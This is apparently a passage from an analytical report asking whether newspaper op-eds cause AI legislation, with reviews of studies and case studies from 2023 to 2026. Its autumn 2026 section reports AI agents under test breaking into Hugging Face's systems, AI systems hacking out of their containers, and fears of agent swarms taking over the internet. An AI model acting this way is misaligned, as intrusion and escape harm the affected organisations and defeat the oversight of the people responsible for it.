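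The effect of a briefing may also depend on who gives it. In 2016 Zelizer repeated the experiment with a disabled veteran who led his own interest group giving some of the briefings, and those had no detectable effect. Legislators may discount someone who plainly wants a bill to pass, but Zelizer did not sit in on the meetings and cannot be sure what the advocate told them. If this explanation is right, legislators may also discount researchers from think tanks with a known position, who look more like the advocate than the intern.

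Zelizer expects much smaller effects on prominent issues, where legislators already have plenty of information and pressure from their party. Contact from voters seems to work better than a briefing. He cites experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan in which voter contact made legislators 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill, roughly three times the effect he found for briefings. Another expert summary probably adds little when parents are already calling about an AI bill, but it could do more for a clause on audits that nobody in the district has heard of.

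## What studies of AI policy have measured

Few researchers have studied how press coverage of AI relates to lawmaking on AI. The most direct test uses data from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Newer studies have far more data on what legislators say about AI, what newspapers write about it and which bills pass, but they examine each separately.

### Congress and The New York Times before ChatGPT

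*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compares how much the public, Congress and the press discussed AI each week from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff used about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI for the public, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress for policymakers, and 5,773 New York Times articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" for the press.

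Schiff then searched these texts for keywords from three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the ethics frame covers issues like bias and human rights, and the competition frame is about losing to China. A text counted under a frame if it contained at least one of that frame's keywords, so it could count under several.

The first tests compared two groups at a time within the same week, after allowing for trends. When Times coverage of AI was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress sent 0.87 more tweets about AI, or 13.1 percent more than the average of 6.66 a week. When Congress's tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher, the Times published 1.57 more articles, or 8.5 percent more.

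| Frame | Congress's tweets when the Times writes more | Times articles when Congress tweets more | Congress's tweets when the public tweets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | +13.1% | +8.5% | +22.4% |
| Innovation | +18.0% | +9.0% | +20.2% |
| Ethics | +13.6% (not significant) | +6.1% (not significant) | +13.1% (not significant) |
| Competition | +3.7% (not significant) | +1.2% (not significant) | +3.7% (not significant) |

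The first row doesn't show that the Times influences Congress more than Congress influences the Times. A comparison within a single week can't establish which of them acted first, and a big AI announcement would raise both estimates. In a simple regression of this kind, both figures come from the same correlation, and they differ mainly because Congress's few tweets vary more around their average than the newspaper's articles do.

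The same problem affects the estimate for the public. People sent more than 31,000 #AI tweets a week, so even a very busy week in Washington would look small as a percentage of that. Schiff contrasts the 22.4 percent with an effect of only 2.4 percent in the other direction and takes this as a sign that the public leads, but the statistical evidence for a link was about equally strong in both directions.

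The percentages for Congress and the Times may also be somewhat high. The paper gives weekly averages of 6.66 tweets and 18.56 articles, but 1,477 tweets and 5,773 articles over three years come to about nine and 37 a week. With these higher averages, the 13.1 percent for Congress would be about 9 percent, and the 8.5 percent for the Times would be about 4 percent.

Schiff also tested all three groups together with a two-week lag, which is a better guide to which group leads the others. The estimated effect of the Times on Congress was positive, but its confidence interval included zero, so the data are compatible with no influence. The public's effect on Congress persisted and accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. However, people who use the hashtag #AI are not typical voters, and Schiff warns that outside events could have affected all three groups.

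The results for frames are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Only the innovation frame showed a link at the usual 5 percent significance level. But Congress sent only about two tweets a week on ethics and fewer than one on competition, so any effect on them would have been hard to detect. The Times's estimated effect on ethics tweets was as large as its effect on AI tweets overall, and it was significant at the 10 percent level. The estimated effects on competition tweets were close to zero.

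The keywords also distinguished poorly between Times articles. About 90 percent of the articles contained an innovation keyword, and more than two-thirds contained one for ethics and one for competition. A long article about biased hiring software could count under competition because of a passing remark about China.

Over the three years, the ethics frame grew from almost none to about half of Congress's tweets on AI, while among the public it rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Congress evidently did not get its interest in ethics from people tweeting #AI, but could have gotten it from the press, experts or scandals. The weekly tests can't settle this because they measure short-term changes around a trend and would miss an influence that built up over years.

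### What tweets can show about law

Tweets have an exact date, and their wording shows which frame a member chose. Researchers rarely get data this precise from private discussions of a bill. But tweeting requires almost nothing of a member and is part of the symbolic agenda. Schiff's data cannot show whether members who tweeted about AI after heavy coverage went on to sponsor a bill, propose an amendment or change a vote.

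The numbers are also small. Congress has 535 voting members, so 1,477 tweets come to fewer than three per seat over three years. The estimated effect of a busy week in the Times was less than one extra tweet from all of Congress. The study did not separate opinion articles from news.

Tweet counts can also understate a frame's importance in legislation. Competition was the rarest of the three frames in Congress's tweets, appearing in 187 of the 1,477, although its share was growing. Yet Schiff notes that competition with China was central to later legislation such as the US Innovation and Competition Act. He suggests that policymakers may have relied on military and geopolitical experts on this issue. He likewise concludes in his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), that experts mainly drove the early AI agenda. If so, an author who wanted to influence China policy in those years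 needed to be among the experts officials consulted, and public attention would have been less useful.

### An experiment with emails

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment with an AI think tank, which they describe in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. Each kind had two versions, one about competition and the economy and one about ethics, and the researchers randomly assigned each office one of the six messages.

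Schiff and Schiff report that one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Another was about growing competition between the United States and China. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. The researchers recorded who clicked on a link for more information, who registered and who attended.

Expert information and stories raised engagement by similar amounts, 28 percent and 34 percent, compared with the plain description of the think tank. These are relative increases, so they may involve few people. If one office in twenty had responded to the plain message, about one in fifteen would have responded to a story.

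Because the messages were randomly assigned, the experiment provides much stronger causal evidence than the tweets do. But it tested emails, not published articles. An email doesn't need an editor's approval, and it reaches legislators who never open the newspaper. The outcomes measured, such as clicks, also fall well short of legislative action. A legislator might click on the story of a wrongful arrest out of curiosity and then vote against limits on facial recognition. Zelizer's briefings, by contrast, changed which bills legislators sponsored.

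The ethics version did as well as the competition version with both parties. This is some evidence against the idea that legislators pay attention to AI only when somebody mentions growth or China. It doesn't show that the two versions are equally good at getting a law passed.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. A think tank could therefore email its op-eds to those offices. It is not known whether a link to an article in a famous newspaper would get more clicks than a link to a fact sheet, but a test would be fairly cheap.

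### What newspapers publish about AI

For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and people from industry co-wrote the other four.

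The number of articles rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the growth came from articles about short-term risks, such as the police using unreliable facial recognition. In the whole collection, 31 articles were mainly about short-term risks and 11 about hypothetical or existential ones. Politicians wrote none of those 11, and 9 of the 14 articles they did write made no argument about risk.

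Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics rather than politicians are steering the Swedish debate on AI. That may be true of the opinion pages, but a count of bylines can't show whether anyone in parliament followed. Bruinsma and colleagues describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI while the European Union wrote the rules, so academics could dominate the opinion pages without putting AI on parliament's agenda. Academics might still have influenced ministers or officials in Brussels, which the study did not examine.

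The Swedish articles also fit poorly with a strict version of indexing, since newspapers published warnings about human extinction that no politician was making on the same pages. However, there are so few articles that one person can matter a lot, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 on long-term risk.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to find reports of harm from AI in news articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, and to sort the harms into seven categories. This gave them 12,385 articles from 105 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

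Coverage varied by country. Social, economic and environmental harms, including inequality, appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles, 37.3 percent of the American ones and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious actors, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, appeared in 38.6 percent of the Australian articles and 31.1 percent of the American ones. Reports about people relying too much on AI or losing control over their own decisions were the least common in every country.

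Within the United States, the researchers also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles in left-wing outlets | Share of articles in right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
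| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The two sides meant different things by "bias", which explains why the third row will surprise anyone who expects the left to write more about discrimination. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were skewed against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour. Legislators who read either could agree that AI is biased and still want opposite laws. Counting only how often each party mentions bias would not reveal this difference.

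Allaham and colleagues could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so their sample probably leaves out many of the newspapers where think tanks most want to publish. Right-wing outlets supplied fewer than 500 of the 7,893 American articles. The study also didn't separate op-eds from news or look at what legislators did.

### How AI became a party issue

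In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022, and traced how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed four AI laws between 2019 and 2022.

In the survey, 65 percent of legislators wanted to start regulating AI rather than wait, with no clear difference between the parties. Given a choice between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans agreed that the social and ethical risks were a major concern. The parties differed more about remedies, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans supporting formal regulation. In addition, 51 percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

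Only 129 of 7,355 offices answered, and those that did were probably more interested in AI than the rest. Still, the respondents shared worries but disagreed about remedies, which matches what Van Aelst noted about Congress.

The Idaho case shows that a bill's requirements can change when its supporters change their argument. The 2019 bill covered software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first warned of racial bias, and the bill would have required proof that the software was free of it. Opponents in the committee called this a solution in search of a problem. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued that people should at least be able to see how the software worked. The legislature dropped the bias requirement, kept the transparency requirement and passed the bill unanimously.

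However, the powerful bail insurance industry also supported the bill. Releasing more defendants without bail would cost insurers money, and the head of their trade association helped to draft and amend the bill. The transparency frame may have won because Republicans could accept it more easily, or because an established industry wanted the bill. The industry's role resembles Culpepper's quiet politics, except that here the industry favoured regulation.

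A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell applicants if AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. It met almost no opposition. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. Ten insurance associations and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups took opposite sides on Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing. That law passed on a party-line vote, and no academics testified on it.

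Six academics supported Colorado's 2022 bill on facial recognition in schools and policing, and some Republicans voted for it. The academics may have helped, but the opposition was also weak. Only two witnesses spoke against the bill, one from an industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition.

From these cases, Jacobson and colleagues argue that an AI bill becomes partisan because of how its supporters define the problem, which remedy they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy area they attach it to, a choice they call "subsystem shopping". A writer who presents a software error as a lack of transparency may therefore attract a broader coalition than one who presents it as racial injustice, but the resulting law may do little about discrimination.

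This advice is plausible, but it is based on only four laws, and bills that failed might have used the same frames. The study also tracked testimony and votes but not press coverage, so it doesn't show whether articles helped make AI partisan.

Its evidence also stops in 2022. Jacobson and colleagues base their claim that cooperation has since become harder on later opinion polls and events in Washington, such as the renaming of the government's AI Safety Institute. Some cooperation between the parties continues. For example, a Republican and a Democrat released GAAIA together in 2026.

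*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines party differences after the release of ChatGPT, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent. Among these, the share about AI and work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches about AI and work still made up only about half a percent of all speeches.

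A language model coded the speeches about work with the speaker's party hidden, and its coding closely matched that of human coders. Of all mentions of remedies, 55.2 percent were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation for workers who lose out 2.3 percent.

Parties gave AI about the same amount of attention but described it differently. Among speeches that took a clear position, roughly nine in ten from radical-left parties presented AI as a threat to work, while 80 to 86 percent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity. Parties in government were more positive than parties in opposition, after allowing for ideology. This fits what Vliegenthart and colleagues found about opposition parties and the news.

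Chueri and Törnberg did not compare the speeches with press coverage, so their study shows how parties talk about AI but not where the parties got their ideas. Allaham and colleagues review several earlier studies that found a sharp rise in news about AI, so coverage and speeches have probably grown together. Researchers could match the speeches with monthly news data from each country to see which changes first.

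### Studies of AI bills

Research on AI bills mostly explains them by party and state conditions. Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, examined more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills were more likely to pass if they had more co-sponsors or if their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* found that there was less AI policymaking in states where unemployment and inflation were rising, and that Democrats were more likely to support consumer protection rules for AI.

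Two Brookings Institution studies look for combinations of conditions that explain where state AI bills are introduced and which ones pass. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* identifies younger, Democratic-leaning states as one group that introduces many AI bills. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* uses six conditions, including the governor's party, to explain which bills pass.

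No published study seems to test whether AI bills follow coverage of AI. Such a study would be difficult to do well because a state with a large technology industry may have both more AI news and more AI bills, and a bill's sponsor may arrange the coverage. A researcher would also have to account for party control, which could decide a bill's fate regardless of coverage.

Researchers could also compare texts. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, applied computational methods to 1,804 state and federal bills and report that AI bills often contain language taken from other AI bills and refined (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). Kim warns against reading too much into such similarities. Many arise because legislators reintroduce a bill in the same state or file near-copies in the same session, and there was little reuse between states from one session to another.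 The same methods could compare bills with the draft laws that some think tanks publish, as long as researchers checked that no earlier bill contained the wording.

### What has changed since the older studies

The data on tweets, emails and the four state laws all predate ChatGPT and are best treated as history. AI was a minor subject for legislators in those years. Jacobson and colleagues count nearly 150 AI bills introduced in the states from 2019 to 2022, and 19 enacted measures specifically about AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, counts 219 AI bills signed into state law in 2025. The definitions behind the two counts may differ, and many of the newer laws do little, but the increase is too large for these factors to explain all of it.

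States that Donald Trump won in 2024 passed more than three-fifths of the 2025 AI laws, though those laws are not necessarily strict.

In 2021, an email about AI often reached offices that had hardly dealt with the subject, and legislators in states without an AI law responded most. There must be fewer such states now, so the same email would probably have a smaller effect. Jacobson and colleagues also report that AI developers' lobbying has become better organised, which gives legislators another source of information and authors more opposition.

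Schiff notes that AI safety has since become a popular frame of its own, and that attention to competition may have grown after 2019. The null result for competition is an especially doubtful guide to the present, since both the White House and the companies now use the race with China to argue about AI laws. None of the journal articles listed in Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (April 2026) repeats the analysis for later years.

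## Did AI articles come before decisions, or cause them?

Researchers have not yet measured what newspaper articles contributed to any AI law, so the remaining evidence comes from individual cases. These are easy to misjudge. An article appears, a decision follows a few weeks later, and the author's employer puts both in its annual report. Four tests help to tell a cause from a coincidence:

1. The article came first. What counts is when officials began working on the decision, which may be months before they announced it.
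2. Someone who made the decision is known to have read the article, because they said so, quoted it or have a colleague who remembers it.
3. The article's wording or remedy reappears in the decision.
4. Rival causes, such as an accident, lobbying or an election, are too weak to explain the decision without the article.

An article published after a policy process began can't have started it, though it might still have changed some details. Being published earlier proves little, since thousands of articles come before any law. It is hard to show that officials read a particular article because they seldom say what they read, so their silence is only weak evidence that they didn't read it.

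How much the third test is worth depends on how rare the wording or remedy is. Imagine that one article in ten really causes the decision that follows it, and that a bill then appears with the article's remedy in it. If the remedy is a common one, such as safety testing, it might turn up in 90 percent of the bills that such articles cause and in 30 percent of the others. The chance that the article was the cause then rises from 10 to 25 percent:

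0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a distinctive phrase from an article appears in only 30 percent of the bills that articles cause, but in 1 percent of other bills. Finding the phrase in a bill would then raise the chance that an article caused the bill from about 10 percent to about 77 percent.

The fourth test requires judging what would have happened without the article. An article can pass even if it wasn't the only cause. For example, it may have brought the decision forward by a month or secured the last vote needed.

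### Yudkowsky in TIME, 2023

On March 29, 2023, TIME published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. A week earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

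The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted those words at a White House briefing and asked whether the idea was as crazy as it sounded. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, said the administration was already working on a government-wide approach to the risks of AI.

The article passes all four tests as a cause of Doocy's question. It came out a day earlier, Doocy had evidently seen it or a report of it, and he used a phrase that was not in the open letter. Without the article, he probably would not have asked about everyone on Earth dying. But a reporter's question is not a government decision, and the answer did not commit the administration to anything new.

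The next major decision was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, seven months later. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, which fell far short of shutting anything down. The administration had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, before either the article or ChatGPT, and by the summer of 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for some kind of regulation. There is better evidence that a Tom Cruise film reached the president than that the article did. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the film, which has a rogue AI as its villain, had added to Biden's worries after he watched it at Camp David.

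Yudkowsky's phrase was still appearing in the press three and a half years after the briefing, though it had not made its way into law. Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, reports in a critical post, *Big AI to humanity*, that a New York Times op-ed of September 11, 2026 had a passage headed "Shut it all down, now". The op-ed considered a global ban on AI research but rejected it on the grounds that society had already bet more than a trillion dollars on AI. An article may well have slow effects of this kind on what people are willing to discuss, but the four tests are poor at detecting them because so much else happens in three years.

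### The ban on state AI laws, 2025

On June 5, 2025, The New York Times published an op-ed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, headlined "Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook". Two weeks earlier, the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Amodei called this far too blunt. He wanted Congress to require developers to publish how they test their models and deal with serious risks. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

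Organised opposition to the ban began before the op-ed, which came out 26 days before the vote. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban on May 16, and about 260 state legislators did the same on June 3. That day Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she had not known that the ban was in it and would have voted no. On June 27, seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the ban, and a Republican senator would find it harder to ignore their own state's governor than the head of an AI company.

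The last few days are also hard to connect with Amodei. Senator Ted Cruz had turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. She then offered the amendment to remove the ban.

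Even Cruz voted for the amendment in the end. Much of the ban's support disappeared when the deal collapsed, so the 99 votes are weak evidence of how many senators anyone had persuaded. Blackburn's change of mind mattered most, and the reasons Blackburn gave are not the ones in the op-ed.

The op-ed's proposed remedy, a transparency standard, is a little better as evidence of influence than its timing. The Senate deleted the ban without putting a transparency standard in its place. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei (2026) lists the op-ed as part of a campaign for transparency and says Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. That help included endorsing bills, so the op-ed was one activity among several. In California, an expert group convened by the governor had already recommended transparency in a draft report of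 March 2025, before Amodei wrote in the Times. GAAIA, the federal bill that Bullock analysed, copies parts of the California law, so Amodei's remedy may eventually reach federal law through a state statute.

The op-ed probably still made a vote against the ban slightly easier to defend. Much of the AI industry favoured the ban, but a senator who disliked it could now point to a leading developer who did not need it. The ban would very likely have failed anyway, because the governors, the attorneys general and Blackburn all opposed it.

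### The executive order of June 2026

On May 4, 2026, The New York Times published an essay by two former White House advisers on AI, Dean Ball, who served under Trump, and Ben Buchanan, who served under Biden. The essay has circulated under two headlines, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (2026) and *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026). The second appears on a repost of the opening paragraphs by the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that employs Ball. Ball and Buchanan argued that AI already posed immediate risks to national security and that Washington lacked both a plan and a sense of urgency.

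Twenty-nine days after two advisers from opposite parties called for urgency, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The administration had spent a year attacking AI regulation, but it was now setting up a way for the government to examine powerful models before release.

Their remedies are mostly missing from the order, however. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile commentary, quotes their main proposal, that "Congress should mandate audits of A.I. developers' safety claims and processes". *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a more sympathetic post on LessWrong, adds that they wanted properly enforced export controls on chips and cooperation with China on catastrophic risks. A second article co-written by Ball, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), came much closer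 to the order. Published in Lawfare a day after the Times essay, it proposed that companies voluntarily let the government test new models shortly before releasing them.

| | Ball and Buchanan, May 4 | Ball and Frazier, May 5 | Executive order, June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are checks compulsory? | Yes, by act of Congress | No | No, and the order rules out licensing |
| Who does the checking? | Independent experts under government oversight | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Several agencies, with the National Security Agency deciding which models count |
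| When? | Audits of developers' claims and processes | Two or three weeks before general release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| What else? | Chip controls, cooperation with China | Federal help for organisations that need to prepare for cyberattacks | Stronger government cyber defences, a clearinghouse for software flaws |

The Lawfare article does well on the third test but fails the first, because it responded to a plan that Ball and Frazier already knew about from the news. They open by citing a New York Times report that the administration is weighing a review system, then explain why the president probably could not make it compulsory.

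The Times essay has the same problem. On the day it came out, the newspaper's reporters revealed that the White House was considering an executive order. Officials had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans the week before, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes two meetings that the Office of the National Cyber Director held in the same week, and a related framework for testing the models that governments use. Both of Axios' sources called the framework fairly far along. One said work on it had begun before Anthropic announced Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington that April.

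Mythos is also a strong rival cause. According to the LessWrong post, the government had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to the model. The post also cites another explanation from the Times, that David Sacks had left his White House duties and that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had taken over much of AI policy. Ball evidently thought Mythos mattered too. In a Lawfare podcast on May 8, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed how the model had reshaped the administration's attitude to AI risk.

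The essay used Mythos as a main piece of evidence. Dossier objects that Buchanan advises Anthropic, which the essay disclosed, and calls the essay a corporate memo. His paid role does not make the argument wrong, and Ball's work for a different employer complicates the charge. But that role does mean that the essay, Anthropic's announcement and Anthropic's conversations with officials were not independent sources of pressure on the White House. If the administration did move in Anthropic's direction, it would be very hard to say which of the three was responsible.

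Someone defending the articles could look at what changed while officials were finishing the order. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked in late May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences. The signed order cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

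Both changes brought the order closer to Ball and Frazier's proposal, which had a short testing period and assigned the testing to CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. This may be a coincidence. BGR reports that some industry officials, who had a direct interest in the result, had pushed for a period of only 14 days. Commerce had already signed testing agreements with the leading companies, so leaving it out of the draft was odder than including it. No drafter appears to have named either article as an influence.

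There is much better evidence that a phone call influenced a decision than that an article did. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of several AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already in the air. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and, in one official's words, "derailed it". He reportedly warned Trump that voluntary review could turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump then told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

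The call came first, Trump certainly heard it, and he repeated its main argument within hours. The case for its influence is weaker on the fourth test, because another source said that Trump simply hates regulation. The call also delayed the order by only twelve days. If a former adviser whom the president listens to could win only a delay and perhaps a shorter testing period, a newspaper essay is unlikely to have produced the order.

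Frazier and Rozenshtein also mention a letter asking for compulsory testing, which Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters sent days before the cancelled ceremony. Neither the letter nor Ball and Buchanan's call for compulsory audits persuaded the White House to make anything compulsory.

Ball and Buchanan had addressed the audit proposal to Congress, where the idea had more support. After Trump signed the order, Representative Lori Trahan complained that no independent auditors check the safety claims of AI companies, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior to Frontier*. Trahan's draft bill, GAAIA, would require independent auditors. But SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had already included independent audits, so GAAIA's resemblance to Ball and Buchanan's essay is weak evidence that Trahan got the idea from them.

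### Autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, many op-eds were calling for AI to be slowed down or for its most advanced forms to be banned, and members of Congress were writing bills to regulate it. The order of events is evidence against the view that articles change decisions, although this episode looks like the best case yet for that view.

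| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Amodei proposes a regulator for AI modelled on the one for aviation |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| Late July | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies sign a petition, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August 26 | METR, an independent evaluator, publishes its investigation of the break-in |
| September 3 | Sam Altman of OpenAI warns that its next models will be sobering for everybody |
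| September 9 | News spreads that an Anthropic researcher has quit over the danger of human extinction |
| September 10 | The press reports that criminals and state-backed groups have misused Anthropic's models |
| September 11 | The New York Times publishes an op-ed on how to stop AI from killing everyone |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; voters in New Jersey question their representative about AI |
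| September 23 | TIME publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence |
| September to December | Members of Congress propose a ban on superintelligence and several laws on advanced AI |

The Wall Street Journal also ran an op-ed in favour of a pause at about this time. Butterick links to it in his September 12 post, but he evidently added to that post later, since it also links to a September 15 news story.

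The New Jersey meeting is the most detailed evidence of what voters were thinking. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes neighbours asking Representative Analilia Mejia, a Democrat, about data centres and about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world. Barrett, who was there, attributes their mood to the break-in, which they had been reading about. They may also have read the op-ed in the previous day's Times, but they are less likely to have absorbed Amodei's 3,800-word piece, which came out on the day of the meeting.

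Even the technical phrase can't be traced to one source, because the researcher who had just left Anthropic had warned about self-improving AI and people had used the term for years. The meeting does show that AI was on the public agenda in one suburban district and that a member of Congress knew it. But it was only one meeting, and a writer on technology policy was more likely than most people to notice the questions about AI.

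The writers were reacting to the same break-in as the voters. Amodei (2026) gives it as one of two reasons for writing *We Must Pace the Frontier*, along with evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. The Times op-ed presented AI systems that hack their way out of their containers as a hypothetical, but Butterick points out that this had already happened. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

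The break-in, like the dosing error in the waterworks, could have separately produced the articles, the voters' questions and the bills. To separate the effect of the op-eds from that of the break-in, a researcher would need legislators who saw the op-eds but had not heard of the break-in, or the reverse. By September, probably few members of Congress fit either description.

Members of Congress and AI companies were already responding to calls for a slowdown weeks before the op-eds, so the two-month gap between the break-in and the op-eds doesn't make the op-eds look more important. It would have if Congress had done nothing in August and started work after September 11. The July petition asked Washington to back an international arrangement that could slow AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Representative Ted Lieu connected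 the petition to a proposed "kill switch" bill. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said on July 29 that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

The wording is no easier to trace. If a senator now talks about "pacing the frontier", the phrase might have come from Amodei's title. But Amodei took it from the petition, which he links to, and Altman says OpenAI helped write the petition's language. The phrase is distinctive enough to trace to a small group of people, but not to one article.

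The bills also had several possible sources. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its remedy is close to Miotti's, but a bill of that scope takes time to draft, so an article published on September 23 is unlikely to have been its origin. By early December there were three other major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of them has become law.

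The September op-ed in the Times emphasized other measures, at least in the proposals that Butterick discusses. One was for the government to investigate AI accidents as it investigates plane crashes, and another was to make researchers announce publicly who was conducting a training run and where. Butterick objects that crash investigators improve safety only because a separate regulator can act on their findings. On this point the bills are closer to Amodei's June essay, which called for an agency that could test models and block their release.

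In June, Anthropic released a legislative proposal on the same day Amodei published his essay, and said it intended to put substantial money behind the proposal. Legislators who liked the idea could have got it from the essay, the proposal, a lobbyist or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted a body to review models before launch.

Of the articles published that autumn, Amodei's September essay has the strongest claim to have caused a decision, because one of its remedies is fairly unusual. It proposed "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside an AI company with employee-level access, check its safety practices and report incidents. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea at once and asked governments to require it of the other leading companies.

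In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has recommended similar steps across the industry. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The November essay also includes "speed limits" among its five principles for legislation.

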